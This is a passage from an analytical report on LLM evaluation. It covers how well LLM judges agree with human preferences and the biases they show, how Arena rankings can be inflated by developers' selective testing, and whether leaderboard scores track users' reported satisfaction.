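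|---|---|---|---|
| All, with inconsistent verdicts counted as ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only those where both judges picked a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The 85% became the best-known result, but it leaves out 36% of the comparisons, which can make a poor judge look better than it is. On a sample of Arena votes, Claude-v1 agreed with voters 84% of the time when both picked a winner, almost as often as GPT-4 (87%). But Claude and the voter both picked a winner in only 48% of cases, compared with 63% for GPT-4, mainly because Claude so often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With all votes included, Claude's agreement was 53% and GPT-4's was 64%.

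A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did, just by varying less in its choices, even if its judgement is no better than a person's. Suppose that on every question 90% of people prefer the same answer. Two random people then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 90% of the time. In this example, GPT-4's 85% would be below the 90% maximum.

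Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models GPT-4 was comparing, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The overall figure therefore partly reflects the choice of six very different models. Similarly, in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), newer LLM judges agreed with each other least when they compared two sizes of the same model, Qwen3.

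When human judges disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The judges called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Its reasoning may have included points they had missed, but people also find confident explanations persuasive even when the explanations are wrong.

### Biases of LLM judges

Zheng and colleagues tested for four weaknesses:

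- **Position.** They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two very similar answers, and swapped their order. GPT-4 kept to its verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. When the judges were inconsistent, they mostly favoured whichever answer came first.
- **Length.** They took 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of it. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.
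- **Own style.** Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to say whether the bias was real.
- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even on some problems that it could solve. This fell to 6 when it had to work out the problem first, and to 3 when it could see a solution that it had written separately.

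Judging in both orders largely removes the effect of position on the final score, but it requires twice as many judgements. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) still found that judges, on average, favoured the first answer in all five languages and on all five criteria tested. On overall quality, they gave the same verdict in both orders 70% of the time. Several of these judges were small or old models, so the best current ones may do better. The bias towards longer answers varied more between judges. GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer 11 percentage points more often than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B chose it slightly less often than people did.

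There is now better evidence that judges favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where each judge ranked its own answers to medical questions with where other judges ranked the same answers. This separates bias from quality, because a good answer should rank highly with every judge. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, and the gap was largest for the two GPT judges. But a biased judge does not always put its own answers first. Qwen 3.5 122B gave its own answers one of the largest boosts in points, yet they won only 30% of the time because they were much weaker than the others.

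### AlpacaEval and length control

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change this score. The reference model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. It fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

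To correct for this, they asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They first fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* tanh(*L*/*σ*) + *cd*)).

Here *a* is the difference in general quality between the model and the reference, *L* is the difference in length between their answers, and *σ* is the standard deviation of *L*. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra words have little effect. The number *d* describes how hard the instruction is for the reference model, and *c* describes how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison. The researchers then set *L* to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

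Suppose *a* and *c* are zero, *b* is 0.8 and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds of a win are 0.61 and the raw win rate is 65%. Setting *L* to zero lowers the win rate to 50%.

Arena's style control uses the same idea but assumes that length has the same effect for every model. AlpacaEval estimates *b* separately for each model, so adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

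With length control, the reference model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. But length control does not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length it was told to aim for.

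Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

### What a near-perfect correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.98 sounds as if the judge could replace Arena's voters. As with WildBench, though, part of the match comes from including models of very different strength. Suppose that people rank ten models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J, and an LLM judge ranks them B, A, D, C, F, E, H, G, J, I. The judge has put A and B the wrong way round, and likewise C and D, and so on down the list. The rank correlation is

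1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 10) / (10 × 99) = 0.94,

where *n* is the number of models and *D* is the difference between a model's two ranks, which is 1 for each of the ten. With 38 models and the same kind of mistake, the correlation would be 0.996. A benchmark could therefore beat AlpacaEval's 0.98 and still be wrong about 19 pairs of neighbours.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in practice in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They ranked 18 models with various LLM judges and compared the rankings with Arena's, leaving out pairs that Arena's voters could not clearly separate. Nearly all the judges did much worse on close pairs. When GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, its agreement with Arena fell by 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, for models within about 40 Arena points of each other,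 so it put roughly another eighth of the pairs in the wrong order.

In November 2026, 40 points was nearly the whole gap between first and 29th place on Arena.

### Arena-Hard and separability

Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to better distinguish similar models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 200,000 Arena prompts on seven qualities, such as how specific they were and how much expertise they needed. The researchers kept the high-scoring prompts and drew two from each of 250 topics. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4. It makes each comparison twice, switching the order of the two answers.

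They also introduced a measure called separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They calculated it for 20 models, or 190 pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs separated | Separability | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 166 | 87.4% | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 158 | 83.2% | 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | 43 | 22.6% | 0.90 |
| Arena | 163 | 85.8% | – |

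MT-Bench's correlation is almost as high as Arena-Hard's, but MT-Bench separates only about a quarter as many pairs of models. A developer usually couldn't use it to find out whether this week's version of a model is better than last week's.

Arena-Hard separates slightly more pairs of models than Arena does, although Arena has thousands of votes for each model. Arena-Hard's prompts are harder, and one judge varies less than a crowd. But the confidence intervals only show how much the same judge's scores might change with other samples of its verdicts, not whether people would agree with them. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, separability was still 83.7%, nearly as high as before, but agreement with Arena's voters fell, with the correlation dropping to 0.77.

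### When averaging helps

Averaging improved the match between GPT-4's ratings and people's in HELM Instruct, but it cancels only random errors. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 55% of requests, and an LLM judge reverses their choice at random on 20% of requests. The judge then picks A on 53% of requests (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2). A's lead is smaller, but enough requests will reliably reveal it.

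Suppose the judge also favors B's answers because they are longer, which lowers A's win rate by another 5 points, to 48%. Adding more requests will then only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

Gao and colleagues found that the judges that best predicted people's choices between two answers did not always rank models best, even when both tests used the same instructions and models. A benchmark's creators therefore need to compare both a judge's individual verdicts and its ranking of models with people's.

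A study of short stories shows how large a shared bias can become. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to stories by ordinary models in 55.2% of comparisons. An LLM judge preferred the reasoning models' stories in 59 of 60 pairs. On Arena's scale, people's preference equals a lead of about 36 points and the judge's a lead of about 700. The judge agreed with people about which group was better overall but greatly exaggerated the difference, and its near-unanimous results did not reflect how many readers preferred the other story.

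### Are newer judges better?

The strongest recent test is *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a voting site for agents that analyse data. Users submit their own data and question, and choose between two complete reports without knowing which models wrote them. The researchers gave 500 of these comparisons to three current judges:

| Judge | Agreement with users' votes | Rank correlation with users' ranking |
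|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

Chance agreement would be about 50%, so these judges were only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Averaging did not make up for the low agreement, since the rankings matched only loosely. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because each of the 12 models appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons. No second user judged the same reports, so it is unclear how much agreement was possible.

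But the judges and the users favored different things. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges did so 56.7% of the time. The judges more often chose the agent that had used more tools. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. They chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in 40.5%.

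This makes the disagreement harder to interpret. If the judges were right about which report was more correct, they may have been better than the users at judging the analysis and worse at predicting which report users would like. An LLM judge that catches errors people miss is useful, but its score no longer estimates human preference.

Extra reasoning helps some judges more than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give a verdict without explaining it first. Most became less consistent, especially the weaker ones, but on hard comparisons a few strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 did as well or slightly better. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Choosing the better of a model's two verdicts helped less as model size increased, because large models were already fairly accurate without reasoning.

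A more consistent judge doesn't necessarily agree more with people. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but they agreed with the humans much less than with each other.

Adding more judges has mixed results, because a vote doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. Li and colleagues raised Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena to 0.97 by combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in models' answers, a majority vote of eight general-purpose judges predicted people's preferences less well than one small model trained on such preferences.

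### Giving the judge a human answer

Lyu and colleagues tried another way to bring LLM judges' verdicts closer to people's, by showing the judges an answer written by a person. Four people compared each of 1,752 pairs of answers, covering 11 kinds of task. The researchers measured how often an LLM judge's verdict matched the majority of three of the people. The fourth person matched that majority 67.0% of the time.

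Seeing the human answer raised GPT-4's agreement from 59.4% to 62.6%, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. The smallest one got worse, perhaps because it could not use the extra text well. The effect on Llama 3.1 70B varied a good deal by task:

| Task | Without human answer | With human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
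| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Writing new text | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Questions without a supplied text | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

Rewriting, classification and combining several documents also improved by 2 to 3 points, while summarisation fell by about 1 point. A human answer helps most when it can show the judge what a correct answer contains. In brainstorming it is only one of many good answers, and a judge may mark down a suggestion for differing from it. Questions without a supplied text were hard for both the LLM judges and people. Always picking the shorter answer matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, more often than any LLM judge did and slightly more often than the fourth person did.

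HREF therefore uses a different method for each task. For open questions and fact checking, a program picks the answer closer in meaning to the human one. The combination reached 69.4%, 3.2 points above Llama 3.1 70B alone. The researchers chose the best method for each task using the same data they report the result on, so the gain is probably a little smaller on new requests.

### Predicting one user's satisfaction

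LLM judges can match outside observers' judgments of user satisfaction quite well. *GAUGE* (2026) had three people rate satisfaction in 150 conversations between agents and simulated users. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.8's ratings had almost the same correlation with theirs. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two LLM judges agreed with observers 59% of the time about which conversation a user would prefer, while the observers agreed with each other only 47% of the time. The judges rarely called a tie, though the observers often did.

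Real users have reasons that an observer cannot see. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalised research assistant that infers a profile of a researcher's interests from papers the researcher has chosen. When the researcher asks a question, the assistant proposes ways to tailor its report, such as adding a section on a particular method, and then writes it.

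In an initial test with simulated users and LLM judges, the assistant outscored its base system on all five measures of report quality. Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each as they used it with their own papers and questions. The participants made 1,044 judgements of its profiles, proposals and reports, and were satisfied in 73% of them. The other judgements revealed nine common faults that the first test had missed. For example, the assistant sometimes overstated what a user knew or proposed a change that would have made the report too narrow.

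The researchers next asked whether LLM judges could have predicted these reactions. For each fault, they matched every output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them as similar in style as possible. Four judges saw the same material as the user, a definition of the fault and six worked examples, and predicted whether the user would be satisfied. Always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better on any fault. The results changed little when the researchers cut the examples to three or none, or when they removed the definitions and asked directly whether the user would be satisfied.

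This is a demanding standard, because a judge that recognised 60% of the disliked outputs and 60% of the liked ones would have some skill but would still be less accurate than always answering "satisfied", which scores 67%. The tests could also have missed a modest ability, since they included only about 280 disliked outputs, split among many faults. Balepur and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more of this feedback might do better.

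Some reactions would still be hard to predict from the text. Users rejected some accurate statements about themselves as unimportant, and turned down some proposals because they doubted the assistant could carry them out.

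## Can a developer raise its score without improving its model?

Yes, a developer can test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. That result will partly reflect chance, although luck alone raises a score less than some critics have suggested. The developer can probably gain more by tuning a version to the tastes of Arena's voters, even if other users would notice no improvement.

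The main evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the battles came from public data, which leaves out unreleased models. To find those, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company, so a few attributions may be wrong.

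"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 unreleased versions from Meta on Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It counted another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. It found none from academic labs.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and competes with the companies the paper criticizes. They began the study because Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models, Aya Expanse, too rarely. They disclose this interest, but it is still a reason to check their larger claims carefully.

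### Choosing the luckiest version

Suppose that a developer tests several versions of a model that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will probably be too high. If each of *N* versions has a true score of *s* and receives *n* votes against roughly equal opponents, the best score will on average be

*s* + *c*_N × 347/√*n*.

The last term is the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score and about half the 95% margin of error. *c*_N is the average highest value among *N* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

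With 27 versions, the best score is therefore about two standard errors above the true score. If each version has 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points and the developer gains about 13 points without improving its model. The table shows the gain for other cases.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
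| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Each additional version adds less to the score. Going from 10 versions to 50 increases the total gain by less than half, while collecting four times as many votes on each version halves the gain.

When one model leads another by 13 points, voters prefer it 51.9% of the time, a difference few users would notice. But 13 points separated first place from seventh in September 2026, so luck can matter a great deal to a company that wants to announce a high rank.

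LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate, about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The formula gives 14 because it ignores ties, which make scores less noisy. If it counted 30% of votes as ties, it would give about 12.

Cohere also tested the effect on Arena itself. It entered two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

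### Luck and real differences

Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains than these. In their main text, they report a simulation in which testing 20 versions added about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena objected in a technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and that it mixes luck with real differences in quality.

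The two can be separated. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the standard error is σ, the best measured score exceeds the family's average by about

*c*_N × √(τ² + σ²),

and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that gain is real. With τ at 25 points, 27 versions and 3,000 votes each, the best version scores about 52 points above the average, and luck accounts for only 3 of them. A gain as large as 50 points therefore requires versions that voters really do like to different degrees, or very few votes.

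Arena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a good defence if the published model is the one that people can use. But a developer that tests 27 versions can still overtake a rival whose versions are better on average but that enters only one. The 49 points of real improvement are also an improvement as judged by Arena's voters, and other people, such as hospital staff, might prefer a different one of the 27 versions.

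### Do later votes remove the luck?

Votes cast after a developer has chosen its version are not affected by the choice. If Arena counted only these, the luck would disappear on average, although the new score would have its own chance error in either direction. If it combines old and new votes, the luck shrinks in proportion to the share of old ones:

remaining gain ≈ initial gain × old votes / (old votes + new votes).

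A gain of 13 points based on 3,000 private votes falls to about 8 after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 27,000. So Arena is right that continued voting makes the bias negligible, but the bias is largest at the model's release, when its developer is most likely to advertise the score.

Arena has sometimes discarded older votes. According to its changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards.

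New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' tastes, because the new voters mostly share them.

### Who receives Arena's data

Developers can use the requests their models receive on Arena to learn what its voters want, and some developers receive far more requests than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which have downloadable weights but restricted licences or undisclosed training data, received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

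LMArena objected to using the figure for open-source models alone, because it leaves out well-known open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena put the share of all open models at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total of the researchers' figures for open-source and open-weight models.

Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. In early 2025, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Chiang and colleagues had designed a different rule, which favours pairs whose result is uncertain, but Singh and colleagues found no sign that Arena was using it.

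Arena reweights votes to keep unequal sampling from biasing the scores, but this cannot equalise access to the data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, whereas one whose model runs on another company's computers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving its model. Testing more versions also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from testing one version to testing three, the share of Arena's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

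Past prompts predict future ones fairly well. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies.

### Training on Arena's data

To find out how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training, but examples from Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the data. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They then compared each copy's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge, and tested each copy on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

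| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the gains did not generalise beyond Arena. They also thought large companies could achieve larger gains, because the researchers had not tuned their training and some companies may have five to ten times as much data.

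LMArena replied that the experiment does not provide evidence about Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses fixed questions and an LLM judge instead of human voters. This difference limits the result, because a model trained for one may not gain as much on the other, even though Arena-Hard ranks existing models much as Arena does.

The MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the model improved only on Arena. Training on real conversations might make a model better at answering open-ended requests from anyone, and a multiple-choice test would not detect that improvement. A better test would have people compare the three copies on requests from a different service. If the copy trained mostly on Arena data won there too, the training would have improved the model and not mainly its score.

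### How removing models can distort the scores

Arena regularly retires models from its battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of the open-weight models and 89% of the open-source models.

The Bradley–Terry model compares a retired language model with a new one indirectly, and this comparison is reliable only if the kinds of request stay the same. On Arena they have changed. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

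In one of the researchers' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. Suppose that early voters bring only the first kind, and later voters bring only the second. If both models stay and are compared equally often in the two periods, B wins 55% of their battles, which puts it 35 points ahead. If Arena retires D after the first period, B's lead is 382 points, because the two models are never compared on the tasks where D is stronger.

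The effect spreads to other models because the scores depend on each other. In the full simulation of four models and 2,000 battles, retiring D halfway through made the scores of B and C too high and those of A and D too low. Reweighting the existing votes would not help, since none of them cover D's performance on the later tasks.

This shows how the distortion could arise, but the researchers did not measure how much retirements changed Arena's real ranking. Few pairs are likely to swap places as dramatically as B and D. The problem is probably most serious when someone compares an old model with a new one, because the old model's narrow confidence interval reflects thousands of votes on requests that people no longer make in the same proportions.

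The same paper warns that retirements could split the models into groups that have never been compared with each other, and the Bradley–Terry model could not then rank one group against another. The researchers demonstrated such errors only in a simulation of seven models with few comparisons linking them. A complete split on Arena seems unlikely as long as new models are compared with existing ones before the existing ones are retired.

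### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute about an Arena score began in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417, enough for second place. Readers soon noticed that Meta had released a different model for download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled the version on Arena as optimised for conversation.

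Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of Arena's policy was not what Arena expected from developers.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control, that version fell from second place to fifth. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

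The fall to 32nd shows that developers can tune a model for Arena very successfully, and that length and formatting probably explain only part of the advantage. It does not show that Meta trained on test questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but people who downloaded Maverick because of its score got a different model from the one voters had rated.

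### What Arena changed

LMArena denied secretly favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena had capacity to test, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

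This weakens the claim of deliberate favouritism more than the claim of unequal benefit, because a university lab with only one model to enter gains nothing from being allowed to test 27.

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. By October 2026, Arena had clearly adopted one of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of unreleased versions | Developers receive these results privately and can withdraw a version during testing | No |
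| Set a public limit on versions per developer, such as three at once | Developers can test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena decides, for reasons such as age, price and availability | No |
| Choose pairs by how uncertain their result is | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience | Partly |
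| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

Arena also introduced a warning label. Under its 2025 policy, it marked a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, and removed the label after 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, it has applied a "preliminary" label to any model it tested anonymously before release. The newer rule covers more models, but Arena now removes the label after "enough" new votes rather than a stated number, so readers can no longer tell how much of the score may still reflect the original luck at that point.

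Another rule addresses the Maverick problem. A developer can now have a score published shortly before a model's general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. A developer can still tune a model for Arena, but has to offer the tuned model to everyone.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose the hidden instructions given to a public model during testing. This provision no longer appears in the October version. Such instructions can change an answer's length and tone, so a company that uses the same model with different instructions may get different answers from the ones Arena's voters judged.

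Dishonest votes can distort rankings too, and Arena now filters out voters whose patterns look statistically abnormal.

### A referee paid by the players

Arena began as a university research project and now earns money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on Arena users' judgements. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. This figure projects recent income over a full year, and the actual total could be lower because customers pay for what they use. IT之家 reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

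This gives Arena a reason to please its largest customers, for example by allowing many private tests. It also has a strong reason to stay neutral, since a ranking that people believed was for sale would soon be worth little. Arena describes its position as "structural neutrality" in TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. None of the evidence shows that it has changed a score for a customer.

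Arena's main safeguards are its published ranking code, a published portion of its votes and a dated record of changes, which it says allow anyone to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check that the published votes produce roughly the published scores. But Singh and colleagues found that the public data leave out battles with unreleased models, so outsiders cannot see how many versions a developer tested or which scores it chose not to publish.

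Some critics object to the votes themselves. Surge AI, a company that sells human judgements of AI answers, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed with far fewer, 17% to 28%, but the battles they judged were more one-sided. Surge AI competes with Arena for customers, so neither company is a disinterested judge of Arena's quality.

Arena could settle part of the argument with little effort by publishing, next to each new score, how many versions the developer tested and how many votes each received. Readers could then estimate how much of the score might be luck.

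## Do the scores match the satisfaction users report?

The available evidence suggests that the scores match users' reported satisfaction only loosely. Assistants whose makers rank far down Arena's leaderboard also get lower ratings from their own users, but among the leading assistants there is no clear relation between rank and satisfaction. Most studies compare ten or fewer models or products, which is too few to settle the question.

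Satisfaction here means how satisfied users say they are when asked, usually on a five- or six-point scale. Behavior such as returning to an assistant or giving up on it is separate evidence.

### What a good test needs

A good test would compare many models, because a handful of points can line up by chance. To find the 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models, statisticians convert *r* to

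*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert the two results back. For a measured correlation of 0.85, this gives:

| Models compared | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.75 to 0.91 |

With seven models, a correlation of 0.85 could mean that the benchmark predicts satisfaction almost perfectly or hardly at all.

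The satisfaction ratings would also have to be collected separately from the benchmark. If the same people vote for an answer and then rate how much they liked it, their votes and ratings will agree even when both reflect a first impression that fades with use.

The models would also need similar users with similar tasks. If programmers use one assistant at work and students use another for homework, a difference between the two groups' ratings may be due entirely to the users and their tasks. Assigning people to models at random solves this, and collecting all the ratings within a few months limits the effect of rising standards.

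### User Reported Scenarios

User Reported Scenarios was an early attempt to build a benchmark around satisfaction. In February 2024 Wang and colleagues asked each participant to submit five to ten conversations and label each with one of six purposes, or "intents": factual questions, professional problems, help with text, advice, creative ideas and leisure. The 712 participants came from 23 countries, and about a third of their 1,846 cases fell under advice, creative ideas or leisure.

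Ten models answered 1,024 of these requests, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10. For each request, GPT-4 received the user's intent, five criteria chosen for that intent, and a reference answer that counted as an 8. For leisure requests, the criteria included how engaging the answer was. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and people had checked them. GPT-4o came first with 8.15, Claude 3 Opus second with 7.50, and DeepSeek's model last with 6.29.

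The researchers report a correlation of 0.95 between these scores and user satisfaction. They had 420 participants rate their satisfaction with language models from 1 to 5 for each of six intents, then correlated the six average ratings with the six average benchmark scores. Both were lower for advice, creative ideas and leisure than for the other three intents. For example, the ten models' benchmark scores averaged 7.49 for help with text and 6.49 for leisure.

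The correlation is therefore across six kinds of task, not across models. It suggests that benchmark scores reflect which tasks language models handle to people's satisfaction, but it can't show whether they reflect which model satisfies people most. Swapping the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model would make the best model the worst, but the average for each intent would stay the same, and so would the correlation of 0.95. Survey participants could not have rated GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, because both came out after the survey. About four-fifths of the conversations they submitted were with ChatGPT.

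Even as evidence about tasks, six points are few. The 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99.

Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 across models between GPT-4's grades and scores based on human preferences. Five annotators compared pairs of answers to 400 of the requests without knowing which models had written them. The researchers left out 50 pairs that the annotators could not decide on and calculated Bradley–Terry scores from the rest, which gave about 70 comparisons per model. The result shows that GPT-4's grades put the models in much the same order as human judges did. This is useful, but it only shows that two preference benchmarks agree, because the annotators had not written the requests and were not reporting satisfaction with anything they had used.

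### A survey of 388 users

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 survey responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Respondents rated every assistant they had used in the past six months from 1 ("extremely dissatisfied") to 5 ("extremely satisfied"). The ratings below come from the second wave of 237 people, because the first version of the form did not list DeepSeek or Mistral. The last column gives the rank of each company's highest-placed model on Arena's text leaderboard in mid-October 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*.

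| Assistant | Raters | Mean satisfaction | 95% interval | Best Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 | 11 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 | 1 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 | 11 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 | 18 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 | 76 |

Three companies share first place because Arena's ranks allow ties. By score, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1451, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1446 and GPT-4.5 with 1441. Google still led later in the survey period. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives that model's release date as 18 November, and *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reports that the model went to the top of the text ranking.

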